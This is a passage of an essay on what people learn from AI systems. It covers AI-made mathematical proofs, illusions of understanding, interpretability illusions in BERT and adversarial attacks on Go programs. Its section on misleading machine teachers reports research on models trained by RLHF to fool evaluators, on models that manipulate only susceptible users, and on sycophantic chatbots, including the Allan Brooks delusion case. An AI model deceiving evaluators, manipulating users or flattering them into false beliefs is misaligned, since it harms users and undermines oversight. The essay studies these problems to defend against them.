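Experts learned new uses for old concepts from the unit distance and 3SUM proofs. Arul Shankar points out that even fixing the primes and varying the number system is a familiar change of perspective in some parts of number theory. The chain of transformations in the Riemann proof might become a new concept if mathematicians can define it simply and use it elsewhere, but they have had only two weeks to try. Since a new definition can take years to enter textbooks, the record of 2026 is weak evidence of how many machine-made concepts mathematicians will eventually adopt.

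Some mathematicians expect people to keep supplying the concepts. At a press conference in July, Yu Deng, who had just won a Fields Medal, predicted that people would come up with new theories and frameworks while AI handled technical details, according to Understanding AI's *Mathematicians are grappling with the possibility that AI might eclipse them*. But he added that what counts as a technical detail would change as AI improved. In August, Noam Brown of OpenAI said that the company's latest model was not building new branches of mathematics or posing interesting conjectures.

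Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal alongside Deng, is more pessimistic. He expects AI to surpass professional mathematicians at what they currently do "very shortly", and he has joined OpenAI's safety team. He doubts that building theories will remain a human speciality, because people once said AI would never do mathematics, and later that it would never do research. The speed of progress since May supports his view. Vamsi Pritham Pingali of the Indian Institute of Science says younger researchers are already losing out, because OpenAI's model has solved entire research programmes and left them little time to adapt.

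Pavel Etingof and Slava Gerovitch of MIT also expect machines to find most new results, but they are more hopeful. In an essay that McBurnett discusses, they imagine AI agents condensing a vast library of machine-made mathematics into a form people can follow, with mathematicians as its interpreters. Etingof has consulted part-time for Anthropic since July, though he says his views predate that work. Their plan would let people keep learning mathematics after they had stopped discovering it, but someone would have to check that the condensed version was faithful to the original.

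Alpöge draws a different lesson from his own proof. He thinks mathematicians still lack the right concepts, and that any real difficulty is a sign that "our setup is just dumb at the moment". If he is right, people may not understand why the Riemann hypothesis is true until someone, or some machine, finds definitions that make most of the 17 million lines unnecessary.

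## When people feel they understand but do not

Levent Alpöge could say which parts of his own proof he did not yet understand. People are often worse at this, even with everyday objects like zippers. In 2002 the Yale psychologists Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil found that people think they know how such objects work until they have to explain them, and called this the illusion of explanatory depth. The illusion can arise without deception, so people could also have it about what they learn from an AI system, even if everything it tells them is true.

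*Understanding, fast and shallow* describes the procedure. Participants learned to use a seven-point scale from examples of shallow, partial and deep understanding, then rated how well they understood the workings of 48 things, including can openers. For four of these, they wrote a step-by-step causal explanation. They also answered a question that required knowing the mechanism, read an expert's explanation and rated themselves again. In an interview with Gareth Cook, *You Do Not Think Alone*, the cognitive scientist Steven Sloman says the first ratings averaged about the middle of the scale. Most people then explained the mechanisms badly, and their ratings fell.

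*Knowing the limits of one's understanding* (Mills and Keil, 2004) reports that adults judge their knowledge of facts, stories and procedures much more accurately than their understanding of how things work. One possible reason is that people answer an easier question than the one they were asked. *Subjective Understanding is Reduced by Mechanistic Framing* points out that someone who asks how a Bluetooth speaker works usually wants to know how to connect a phone to it, not how short-range radio works. A person who can use a zipper may therefore honestly say they know how it works.

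Silk-Eglit and Kurtz (2011), in *Types of Cognitive Content and the Role of Relational Processing*, raise the related objection that the ratings before and after the explanation may concern different kinds of knowledge. If so, people may judge their own understanding better than the experiment suggests. But confusing the two kinds still matters when someone learns from a machine. A chess player who says they understand AlphaZero's idea may mean only that they can follow its moves.

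People also overrate their understanding of AI systems themselves. *Irresponsible Counselors* (2026) describes a study by Chromik and colleagues in which people read explanations of a system's behaviour and felt they understood it, but were poor at predicting its decisions in new cases.

### Understanding borrowed from others

People have to rely on what others know, and they easily confuse it with their own knowledge. In *Artificial intelligence and illusions of understanding in scientific research* (2024), the anthropologist Lisa Messeri and the psychologist M. J. Crockett argue that scientists who work with AI are prone to the same mistake. They cite an experiment in which people claimed to understand a phenomenon better after learning that scientists understood it, although nobody had explained it to them. In other experiments, people mistook what they could look up online for what they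 knew.

Messeri and Crockett expect AI to encourage a false sense of understanding because it seems objective and seems to understand more deeply than any human expert. For example, a scientist whose model predicts a phenomenon with 97% accuracy may believe they understand the phenomenon, although an accurate model can have little to do with the process that produced the data.

They also describe two illusions that a whole field could share. Scientists might think they are exploring every testable hypothesis when they are exploring only those that AI can test. They might also think that AI has no point of view, when it reflects its training data and its makers. The search for machine concepts carries the first risk, because researchers who look only for concepts that form straight directions in a network may come to think that the network has no others.

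Their case is stronger for individuals than for whole fields, because the experiments they cite mostly tested people on small tasks, and the narrowing of science is a forecast. They don't oppose all use of AI, and they suggest the risk may be low when researchers use it for work they could do themselves, such as writing code. But this reassurance doesn't apply to work that requires a machine's unfamiliar concepts, because nobody can yet do that work themselves.

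A later essay on the same theme, *Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* by Shiffrin, Stigler and Keil (2026), argues that scientists in general overestimate what they understand. Haaf, Cruz and Giacobello (2026), in *Imprecision Can Promote Illusions of Understanding*, criticize the essay for not defining its terms precisely enough. Heck (2026), in *Uncovering Illusions of Understanding*, observes that every explanation is incomplete, and advises scientists to treat their explanations as provisional and try to refute them. Motz, Magliano and colleagues (2026), in *What Understanding Is For*, judge understanding by whether it is good enough for its purpose. This standard is sensible but can be demanding. A chess player needs very little understanding to follow a program's advice, but to reject bad advice they need to know when the idea behind it fails.

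*Against the Pathologization of Scientific Understanding* objects that the essay mistakes the limits of individuals for failures of science as a system. For example, Kevin Buzzard told Live Science, in *Proof by intimidation*, that some mathematics papers have 20 authors who each understand only their own part, and that this is fine. This works because somebody understands each part. If a machine supplies a part that nobody understands, mathematicians cannot rely on a colleague's knowledge of it. *Illusions of Understanding from Outsourcing Thinking to LLMs* sides with Messeri and Crockett, and warns that replacing one's own thinking with a model's output adds avoidable illusions to the unavoidable ones.

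Others think that science can absorb AI as it has absorbed earlier tools. According to *What Understanding Means in AI-Laden Astronomy* (Ting, Curtis-Trudel and Yao, 2026), astronomers once dismissed simulations as not real theory but now accept them as long as somebody keeps checking them against observations. In *A New Account of Pragmatic Understanding* (2025), the philosopher Michael Stuart argues that some skills are a kind of understanding, so a person who has learned to spot tumours in X-rays understands something about them, even if they can't describe their method. The Transmitter's *Can AI do neuroscience without understanding* goes further, arguing that the public pays for the benefits of science, not for scientists' understanding.

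On Stuart's view, a grandmaster could understand one of AlphaZero's concepts without being able to put it into words. But Stuart also holds that a skill is better developed the more it survives changes in the environment. A feeling of understanding doesn't show that a skill would survive such changes, so someone still has to test the skill.

### One neuron, three meanings

Researchers who look for concepts inside networks can fool themselves too. In *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021) studied Google's language model BERT, which represents each sentence as a list of 768 numbers that they call neurons. To find out what a neuron stands for, they looked at the sentences that activated it most strongly.

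Among 164,246 questions from the website Quora, neuron 221 responded most to questions about the meaning of songs, such as Eric Clapton's "Angel". In sentences from Wikipedia, it responded most to historical events with a date at the start, and in sentences from novels, to people taking things from a pocket or a briefcase. Someone who saw only the Quora questions would probably have labelled it a detector for song titles.

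Bolukbasi and colleagues then checked how common this was. Two people looked at sets of ten sentences without knowing how the researchers had chosen them. Both found a pattern in the top sentences for 20 of 25 neurons, but in only 4 of 29 sets of randomly chosen sentences. Both also found patterns for 27 of 33 random directions in the space of 768 numbers, which nobody had any reason to think stood for concepts, so the patterns alone don't show that neurons have meanings. Across the study's four collections of text, each neuron had an average of 2.5 different patterns.

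The explanation is partly geometric. The model places similar sentences close together, so the sentences furthest in any direction are likely to be neighbours and therefore similar. Each collection of text also occupies its own region, so what these sentences have in common can differ between collections. Imagine several towns where shops of the same kind stand side by side. The ten northernmost shops might all be bakeries in one town and garages in the next, so finding bakeries there would not show that "north" means "bakery".

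Some labels may still be accurate. Bolukbasi and colleagues found directions along which a word became steadily more or less common, and a few of these trends held in more than one collection. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) argues that the illusion is less likely for neurons that predict a particular next word, especially when researchers draw on varied text, though it could still occur.

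The problem also remains when the labels are automated. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (2025) applied sparse autoencoders to networks with random parameters, which had learned nothing. The resulting features scored surprisingly close to those from a trained network on an automatic test of how well people could interpret them. A good score on such a test is therefore weak evidence that a feature represents something the network has learned.

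### Sure of the answer after asking a chatbot

Several recent experiments have compared how much people think they have learned from a language model with how much they can demonstrate. Eleftheriou, Pallis and Constantinides (2026), in *Confidence Without Competence in AI-Assisted Knowledge Work*, gave 85 people, mostly students, six to eight minutes to learn a university-level concept and 10 to 15 minutes to solve a puzzle about weighing coins. Some used an ordinary chatbot, and others used one of three versions designed to make them think harder. Afterwards they rated their understanding and answered an open question, which a researcher marked.

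On the concept task, people who used the ordinary chatbot rated their understanding at 4.65 on a scale from 1 to 5, but scored 1.90 out of 3. People whose chatbot encouraged them to explain the idea to themselves rated their understanding lower, at 4.32, but scored higher, at 2.36. On a common scale of 0 to 100, the first group's rating exceeded its score by 28 points and the second group's by four.

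These scales aren't really equivalent, because nobody told participants what mark a "5" stood for. The difference in scores on this task could also be due to chance. The puzzle gives firmer evidence about learning. People who used the ordinary chatbot scored 1.40 out of 4, and those who received guided hints scored about 45% higher without finding the work more demanding. But no group studied without a chatbot, so the experiment can't show whether chatbots make people more overconfident than textbooks do.

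People also misjudge answers they produce with AI. In *AI Makes You Smarter, But None The Wiser* (Fernandes, Villa and colleagues, 2024), 246 people used AI to solve 20 logic problems from a law school admission test. According to WBUR (2026), people with AI scored about three points higher than people without it, but overestimated their scores by about four points. According to Aalto University's *AI use makes us overestimate our cognitive performance*, which describes this and a second experiment, participants could earn extra money by judging their performance accurately, and most rarely asked ChatGPT more than one thing per problem. Participants had the AI throughout, so the results concern the quality of their answers, not what they learned.

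AI can narrow the gap between people's confidence and their performance. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) found that novices were far too confident with or without a language model, but less so with one. When they said they were 100% sure, those with a model averaged about 45% accuracy and those without one about 35%. More of their confidence was justified because the model had improved their answers. This helps people who will always have the model, but they could give better answers without understanding them any better.

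Two findings suggest that people who use AI can feel they understand something when they do not. In *Beware of Metacognitive Laziness* (2024), students who used ChatGPT wrote better essays than the other groups but did not gain more knowledge or apply it better elsewhere. *Designing Against Deskilling* (2026) cites an experiment in which students practised with unrestricted access to a language model, did worse in a later exam without it, and did not notice the decline.

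*Learning Science and the Illusion of Understanding* (2025) reports that, among people who watched explanatory videos, the quarter with the lowest test scores thought they understood much more than they did, while the top quarter slightly underrated themselves. But chance alone can produce much of this pattern, so it is weak evidence that people who learn least overrate themselves most. Suppose everyone knows 60% of the material and says so. On a short test, luck might give some people 45% and others 75%. The low scorers would then appear to overrate themselves by 15 points, and the high scorers to underrate themselves by as much, although all of them had judged their knowledge correctly. Haaf and colleagues want researchers to treat this effect, known as regression to the mean, more carefully.

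Terence Tao told Live Science that readers could often tell a poor mathematical argument from its style, because weak mathematicians used to write badly and stress the wrong things. Readers have lost this warning sign with AI proofs, which look convincing whether they are right or wrong. Tao thinks that requiring AI to write its proofs in a language such as Lean would solve most of the problem.

### When the stronger player is wrong

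A learner can also understand a machine's concept correctly and still be wrong, because the concept itself is faulty. In Go, a player captures a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Sometimes a group forms a closed ring around a few of the opponent's stones, and the opponent then surrounds the ring from outside. Superhuman programs often treated such a ring as safe when it was about to be captured.

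*Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) found this weakness by training an adversary program to beat KataGo. The adversary could win even when KataGo's search made ten million visits before each move, so more calculation did not correct the misjudgement. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the method from the adversary and then convincingly beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

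KataGo's developer responded by training it on positions of this kind. *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that an updated adversary still won 65% of its games against a version from December 2023, and that another adversary beat the May 2024 version. People can easily respond correctly to the shapes involved.

A professional who had learned to judge which groups are safe exactly as KataGo does would repeat its mistakes about ring-shaped groups. A test that counted agreement with KataGo as correct, as the grandmasters' puzzles did with AlphaZero, would mark those mistakes as correct. Checking against a second program might not have exposed them, because the same attack worked against several programs.

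Players could recognise this mistake because they already had the concepts of a safe group and a captured one, and the rules define when a capture has happened. With a concept only the machine had, like the pattern K, they would have had much less basis for recognising a mistake. But the case is also encouraging, because a person learned from one machine how to tell when another was wrong.

### Tests that expose the illusion

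A tester can use new cases to identify a learner who only feels that they understand, as long as memorised examples don't help with those cases. To identify a learner who has copied a teacher's mistake, the tester has to ask where the concept fails and check the answers against something independent, such as the rules of Go or a patient's records.

Learners may also improve for reasons unrelated to the concept, such as extra attention or a habit of looking for surprises. To rule this out, researchers should give some learners a placebo, a lesson that looks just as informative but doesn't contain the concept. For AlphaZero, the placebo could be puzzles selected with a random direction in the network. Schut and colleagues compared their student networks with others trained on random positions, but Bolukbasi's results suggest that this comparison is too easy, because random sentences seldom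 showed a pattern while sentences chosen along a random direction usually did.

The main teaching experiments did better on new cases than on the other tests:

| What people learned | New cases | Where the concept fails | Comparison with another lesson |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero's chess concepts | Improved, but on weak evidence | Not tested | None for the grandmasters |
| Accepting early losses | Passed | Not tested | Passed, against lessons from human players |
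| Planning from the end | Passed, though weakly on the road trip | Failed | Passed, against feedback on moves |
| Telling men's retinas from women's | Passed | Not tested | None |
| Adapting a risk score, from Wang and colleagues | Passed | Passed for a change of task, not tested for the AI's mistakes | Passed, against other explanations |

None of the comparison lessons was a true placebo, because they all contained some real information. But they did control for learners' time and effort, so the three studies that used them give better evidence that the lesson's content mattered.

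Wang and colleagues came closest to testing where a concept fails, because their participants had to use the right rule for each of two AI systems. The participants did not have to catch either system's mistakes.

Go players who have trained with KataGo could take a stricter test. A researcher could show them KataGo's assessments of 50 groups of stones, including some ring-shaped groups that it misjudges, and ask which they would reject. Playing out the positions would show which assessments were correct.

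## How a machine teacher can mislead through the concepts it chooses

People can misjudge how much they have learned even from an honest teacher. A teacher that gains from a particular mistake can also cause it through the concepts it teaches, without saying anything false. These concepts determine which cases the learner treats as alike. Somebody might check a false statement, but people seldom look for differences between cases they have learned to treat as alike. The learner also applies the concepts to later cases, including ones the teacher never mentioned.

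### Ninety safe patients and ten in danger

Suppose an AI system teaches hospital staff to recognise "settled" patients after an operation, meaning those whose temperature, pulse and blood pressure have been normal for a day. If sent home, 90 of the next 100 settled patients would recover safely and 10 would have a dangerous relapse. All 10 have been sleeping badly, but only 2 of the other 90 have. The hospital's owners want to free beds, and the system never mentions sleep.

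The staff learn from the machine teacher that 90% of settled patients recover at home without trouble, and that unsettled patients do much worse. Both claims are true. Suppose that one more night in hospital prevents a relapse, and that a relapse at home is five times as bad as an extra night.

| What the staff do | Extra nights (1 point each) | Relapses at home (5 points each) | Total harm |
|---|---|---|---|
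| Keep all 100 patients | 100 | 0 | 100 |
| Send all 100 home | 0 | 10 | 50 |
| Keep the 12 who sleep badly | 12 | 0 | 12 |

Staff who know only what the system taught them would never think of the third option, so they sensibly send everyone home. They would pass a test on new patients, because they identify settled patients correctly and know how many will relapse. But they wrongly attribute the ten relapses to bad luck, when they could have predicted them by asking about sleep.

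A nurse who already suspected that poor sleep was a bad sign would be harder to mislead, but learners may have no prior suspicions about a concept that only the machine has.

The system might leave out sleep because its training rewarded lessons that staff liked, or because the staff were already keen to send people home and it went along with them. The owners or the system itself might also intend to deceive. These causes can occur together, but researchers have studied them in different ways.

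### Training on approval

Companies train chatbots partly on people's ratings of their answers, a method called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). If raters cannot tell a correct answer from a convincing but wrong one, the training rewards both. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong et al., 2024) tested this on two small models. One answered questions about long passages and argued for its answers, and the other wrote programs. Thirty-five experienced readers had three minutes to judge each answer, and ten students who knew how to program had ten minutes to judge each program.

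| Task, and what the training rewarded | Rise in approval (percentage points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Questions, general chatbot ratings | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, passing two easy tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

The outputs were barely more likely to be correct than before. The first model had become better at defending wrong answers with selected or invented evidence. Some of the second model's faulty programs passed every test the judges wrote.

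Chandna, Fluri and Carroll have since found serious problems with the set-up. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, they report that the code cut the passages so short that about 87% of the questions became unanswerable, and that the model that scored the answers during training never saw the passages. When they corrected these problems and switched to a newer model, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three set-ups, without human judges. Wen's team replied, in the LessWrong version of the critique, that it withheld the passages to imitate people who have no time to check long documents.

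The critics are right that this makes the experiment weak evidence about ordinary training. But a judge who can't see the passage is much like a person who lacks the machine's concept, because both can assess only how good an argument sounds. The experiment may therefore be better evidence about that person's situation than about the chatbots of 2024.

*Machine Bullshit* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) later examined statements that are true but misleading, such as praising a fund's past returns without mentioning its risks. It compared AI shopping assistants before and after training for customer satisfaction. Training raised the rate at which assistants implied that a product had a feature the customer wanted, despite having information that it didn't, from 12% to 68%. The assistants' internal probabilities suggested that training had not confused them about the products. Misleading truths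 also became more common, and after training they were the tactic most strongly associated with bad purchases, ahead of claims without evidence. However, a language model labelled the statements, and people who labelled similar ones barely agreed on which were misleading.

Approval training can also produce a teacher that misleads only some of its pupils. Williams and Carroll (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained models on ratings from simulated users. Even when only 2% of these users were open to manipulation, the models learned to identify and manipulate them while behaving well with the rest. At that rate, an inspector who read 20 random conversations would have a two-in-three chance of seeing nothing wrong.

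### When the idea comes from the learner

A chatbot can also mislead by supporting whatever the learner already thinks. In *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI*, Batista and Griffiths (2026) asked 557 people to work out a rule for sets of three numbers, starting from the example 2, 4, 6. The rule was that all the numbers had to be even, but many people start with a narrower rule, such as "numbers that go up by two". In each of three rounds, participants told a chatbot their guess, and it gave them another example.

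When the examples came from a random list, 29.5% of participants found the rule. Only 5.9% of those using the ordinary GPT-5.1 chatbot found it, and participants in that group grew more confident as they went on. An example such as 8, 10, 12 satisfies the rule, but someone who already thinks the numbers must increase by two learns nothing from it. More people dropped out of the random-list group than the other groups, but too few to explain a fivefold difference.

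Careful reasoning does not fully protect a user from being misled. *Sycophantic Chatbots Cause Delusional Spiraling, Even in Ideal Bayesians* (Chandra, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues, 2026) simulates a perfectly rational user choosing between a true and a false hypothesis. In each round, the chatbot sees two facts and reports one. Each fact has a 60% chance of supporting the true hypothesis and a 40% chance of supporting the false one. A user who thinks the chatbot picks at random multiplies the odds of a hypothesis by 0.6/0.4 = 1.5 whenever a reported fact supports it.

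If the user voices the false hypothesis and the chatbot agrees whenever it truthfully can, the user hears a supporting fact unless both facts point the other way. The probability of hearing one is therefore 1 − 0.6² = 0.64, instead of 0.4. If the user starts at even odds, a surplus of 12 supporting facts makes them more than 99% sure of the falsehood, because 1.5¹² is about 130.

Chandra and colleagues simulated 10,000 conversations of 100 rounds for each level of flattery. Even a chatbot that flattered the user in only one round out of ten, and never said anything false, led more users to that degree of certainty than an impartial one. Users who knew that the chatbot might be flattering them were misled much less often, but some still were. A truthful flatterer misled these users more than one that made things up, probably because selective facts are harder to detect than invented ones.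 The simulation shows that true statements can mislead a perfect reasoner, but it doesn't measure how often they mislead people.

The best-documented human case is that of Allan Brooks, a corporate recruiter from the Toronto area. According to Michigan Public (2026), he asked ChatGPT a question about pi in May 2025, and it soon told him he was creating a new framework for understanding the world. When he objected that he had not finished high school, ChatGPT countered the objection. According to DT Next's reprint of the New York Times investigation, ChatGPT called the framework "Chronoarithmics", among other names, and said it could have valuable uses.

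Brooks spent nearly 300 hours on the conversation over about three weeks. According to a summary of Hill and Freedman's investigation, *Chatbots Can Go Into a Delusional Spiral. Here’s How It Happens* (2025), he came to believe that his theory could break encryption and make things levitate, and he contacted cybersecurity agencies. He repeatedly asked whether the theory was real, and ChatGPT always reassured him. According to Chandra and colleagues, he eventually suspected ChatGPT of flattery but carried on. The delusion ended only when a second chatbot, Google's Gemini, told him the theory wasn't real.

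Brooks is suing OpenAI (Milton, 2026, *Man vs. Machine*), so he has an interest in how people see the case. But the reporters did not have to rely on his memory, because they had a transcript that Futurism puts at 3,000 pages. The outcome could have happened without anyone intending it. Longreads cites Amanda Askell, who works on Claude's behaviour at Anthropic, as saying that chatbots can have difficulty detecting when a long conversation has become absurd.

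Brooks started with new words, like the children in Susan Carey's account of counting, but he relied on the system that supplied them to check whether they meant anything.

### Deception on purpose

*Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs* (Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which researchers instructed a model to deceive. In it, 589 people rated the truth of 20 news headlines from 1 to 5, saw an AI system's verdict and then revised their ratings. Some people also saw an explanation for the verdict. A wrong verdict alone raised belief in false headlines by 0.71 points, and a deceptive explanation raised it by another 0.32. For true headlines, a wrong verdict alone lowered belief by 1.72 points, and a deceptive explanation lowered it by another 0.72.

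Deceptive explanations also changed ratings more than honest ones. This may have little to do with deception, because someone who already rates a true headline 4 can raise that rating by only one point but lower it by three. The study's 2024 preprint, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing*, also used trivia, and its printed example wrongly lists "The black box in a plane is black" as true. Flight recorders are orange, so the explanation labeled deceptive is correct. This error doesn't affect the headline results.

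People who did well on a test of careful thinking were no better protected. Participants did find false headlines less believable when the explanation would not have supported the verdict even if it were true. Checking the logic would not help the hospital staff, however, because all their inferences from the system's statements were valid.

Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025), in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, measured how far AI systems can shift political opinions. They had 76,977 British adults each talk to one of 19 models about one of 707 issues. Models told simply to be persuasive moved opinions by 8.3 points on a 100-point scale, and models told to use facts and evidence moved them by 10.6. Tailoring the argument to the individual added less than half a point. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

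In 2026 some of the same researchers compared AI with 56 elite debaters, who chose the issues and prepared for about eight hours each (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). The debaters moved opinions by 8.3 points, and AI moved them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. AI's replies averaged 294 words, and the debaters' averaged 54. When the researchers limited AI to human speed and length, debaters who had received extra coaching were just as persuasive as AI.

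Much of the machine's advantage therefore seems to come from how much information it can supply, and it also chooses what to supply. But these experiments didn't teach anyone a new way of sorting cases, so they don't show whether choosing a learner's concepts has more influence than choosing their facts. *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) adds that earlier research concentrated on public policy and on participants in Britain and the United States.

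### What a learner can do

The hospital staff could keep their own count of relapses, which the system can't influence. They also need their own definition of a relapse, since a system that supplied one could word it to exclude some of its failures. Model developers can also judge advice by its consequences during training. In *RLHS* (2025), raters saw simulated consequences of a model's advice before they scored it, and the resulting models were more useful to people than models trained on immediate ratings. Checking consequences helps less when they take years to appear, or when the teacher can anticipate the check, as with the faulty programs that passed their judges' tests.

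Learners can also study examples that the teacher did not select. If the staff looked up 10 settled patients at random, they would have a 33% chance of finding no relapses, but with 30 patients the chance would be about 2%. Detecting rare dangers takes far larger samples. If one patient in 1,000 relapsed, a random sample of 30 would include no relapses 97% of the time. And if only the machine can tell which cases fall under a concept, as with the chess pattern K, learners can't collect examples without asking the machine to label them.

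Consulting several teachers helps if they leave out different things. Suppose each of three systems has a 30% chance of leaving out sleep. If their omissions are independent, the chance that all three leave it out is 0.3³, or 2.7%. If they all learned from the same records and the same kind of ratings, that chance could be close to 30%. Consulting Gemini helped Brooks even though developers train chatbots in similar ways, perhaps because Gemini had not already exchanged three weeks of enthusiastic messages with him about his theory.

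The most direct defence is to look for differences between cases that a concept groups together. The staff could compare settled patients who relapsed with those who did not, but this would reveal a difference in sleep only if somebody had recorded how the patients slept. Asking the system what differs is less reliable, because it could truthfully mention a difference that doesn't matter.

Researchers could look inside the system instead, but Wen and colleagues found that this can fail too. They tried a method that had detected flawed code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write such code. The method did little better than chance on their own model, whose misleading behavior had come from its training rewards.

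### Human teachers do it too

People have always learned from teachers who choose what to pass on. Chandra and colleagues compare flattering chatbots to the yes-men around powerful people, and cite an economics result in which a prosecutor wins more convictions by choosing evidence strategically, even though the judge knows the strategy. The debaters in the 2026 experiment also changed people's minds. Machines may differ mainly in reach, since one popular system can leave out the same things for millions of people, whereas human teachers tend to leave out different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cites some theoretical work and simulations suggesting that the cost of reaching people and the difficulty of persuading them will limit the effects.

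Learning a slanted concept can still be better than trusting the machine blindly. Staff who obeyed the instruction to send each patient home would see the same ten relapses. But staff who know what "settled" means can pick out the settled patients, notice that one in ten of them relapses, and start looking for the reason. A colleague could also correct them just by telling them to ask how the patient slept.

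Experiments only modestly support this argument. In the 2026 persuasion study, AI outperformed human persuaders by 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and by 7.0 among those who knew less, but this compares two kinds of persuader and doesn't show that knowledgeable people resisted both. In Danry's study, people who rated themselves as knowledgeable were slightly more likely to believe false headlines that came with deceptive explanations. Knowing a subject may protect people a little, but those who only think they know it may be easier to mislead.

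People can also choose not to learn a concept from a machine. Brooks would have been better off never hearing of Chronoarithmics, and a hospital that can't track what happens to its patients at home might do better to keep its old discharge rules.

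## Measured limits on how fast people learn

Even with an honest teacher, people can learn only a limited number of a machine's concepts. Christiano and colleagues argued that gradient descent may reach some knowledge with less effort than human science, but they did not estimate how many new concepts a person can learn in a year, and nobody seems to have measured this directly. Psychologists and economists have measured related quantities, such as how many patterns chess masters know and how long inventors train.

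### Fifty thousand patterns in ten years

In 1973 the psychologists William Chase and Herbert Simon showed chess players a position for a few seconds and asked them to rebuild it from memory. Strong players did far better than weak ones when the position came from a real game. Chase and Simon proposed that experts remember familiar groups of up to four or five pieces as single units, which they called chunks. According to *Five Seconds or Sixty?*, a later paper on chess memory, they first estimated that an expert knows 50,000 chunks. Simon and Kevin Gilmartin extrapolated from a computer simulation and put the number between 10,000 and 100,000.

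Simon and Chase also thought that becoming a grandmaster took about ten years of intense study. Someone who learns 50,000 chunks in ten years learns about 14 a day. But Fernand Gobet and Guillermo Campitelli later found that some Argentine players reached master level after about 3,000 hours of practice, while others needed more than 23,000.

A chunk is usually much narrower than a concept. A castled king behind three pawns is one chunk, but the concept of a pin covers thousands of positions that look different. Masters also know many things that each apply to only one position. Researchers who analysed 76,562 games from 2008 estimated that masters have memorised about 100,000 opening moves. The figure of 14 a day is therefore a rate for storing patterns, and people probably acquire concepts much more slowly.

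People can also hold only a few units in mind at once. Chase and Simon assumed about seven, and later researchers lowered this to about four for visual material. Four units of five chess pieces each would total only 20 pieces, yet one master trained himself to recall up to nine boards, placing as many as 160 pieces correctly. Gobet and Simon therefore proposed that experts also store larger patterns, called templates, in long-term memory. People can get around the limit on working memory by learning bigger units, but they have to know the smaller ones first.

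### Ten bits a second

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that human behaviour carries about 10 bits of information a second. One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. A fast typist, for example, writes 120 words a minute, or about ten characters a second. English is predictable enough that each character carries only about one bit, so the typist produces about 10 bits a second. Typists slow down sharply when they copy random letters.

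Zheng and Meister collected similar figures for other tasks:

| Task | Bits per second |
|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits for five minutes (world record) | 4.9 |
| Typing English | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 11.8 |
| Listening to English | about 13 |
| Memorising a pack of cards (world record) | 17.7 |
| Reading English | 28–45 |
| Speaking, across 17 languages | 39 |

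Ten is therefore only a rough average. In *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*, Angle puts the ceiling at 50. He has a commercial interest in the question because he writes for Paradromics, which makes brain implants, but several of Zheng and Meister's own figures are well above ten.

The neuroscientist Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that he accepts the estimate for conscious tasks, but that it leaves out unconscious control of the body, such as keeping one's balance. People may also learn unconsciously, as perhaps happened when some learned to tell men's retinas from women's. Zheng and Meister reply that such learning can involve very little information. Kittens that grow up seeing only near-vertical stripes develop differently wired brains, but the range of angles they adapted to takes only about two bits to describe. This is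 a good answer for basic vision, but it may not apply to an expert's intuitions.

The estimate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, as *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains, so it also doesn't measure thought. A grandmaster who spends ten minutes choosing one of 32 legal moves produces at most five bits, however much they considered.

At 10 bits a second, someone who took in information day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes, according to Zheng and Meister. That is little by a computer's standards, but it may be plenty for learning concepts. A chess player who studies for 10,000 hours at 10 bits a second takes in 360 million bits, or 7,200 for each of 50,000 chunks. A chunk of five pieces takes only about 48 bits to specify, since each piece is one of 12 kinds on one of 64 squares. The player therefore takes in about 150 times as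 much information as a list of the chunks would contain. They presumably spend most of their time finding out which patterns matter and practising them, and a good teacher could save them some of that time.

### Longer training and narrower experts

People already struggle to keep up with knowledge that other people produce. Jones (2008), in *The Burden of Knowledge and the ‘Death of the Renaissance Man’*, argues that inventors have to learn more as knowledge accumulates. They can study for longer or specialise more narrowly, but specialists have to work in teams. In his example, Ted Hoff and Stan Mazor designed the microprocessor's architecture but didn't know how to turn it into a working chip, so they needed Federico Faggin.

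Benjamin Jones, an economist at Northwestern University, studied 2.1 million US patents from 1975 to 1999. The average number of inventors on a patent rose from 1.73 to 2.33, and inventors who worked alone became less likely to switch fields between patents. Among people who received their first patent between the ages of 25 and 35, the average age at first patent rose by 0.66 years per decade. Jones found birth dates for only about a quarter of the inventors he searched for, and they were not a random sample, so the age result is less certain than the team-size result.

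Marginal Revolution's *Age and Great Invention* (2011) quotes an abstract in which Jones also reports that Nobel laureates and great inventors at the end of the twentieth century were, on average, six years older when they did their best-known work than those at the start. They did not make up for their later start by being more productive later in life.

More encouragingly, Jones found that in fields where patents build on more prior work, inventors specialise more and form larger teams, but do not start later. They seem to cope with a deeper field by learning a narrower part of it. This would not be possible if every new idea required all the earlier ones.

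### A model of coverage and delay

A simple model can show which of these limits matters most. It is only an illustration, and its numbers are invented. Suppose machines produce m useful new concepts a year, and each of n specialists learns h of them. Some of this learning overlaps, because several people learn the same concept. If s is the share of all learning that only duplicates what another specialist has learned, then

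coverage = n × h × (1 − s) / m

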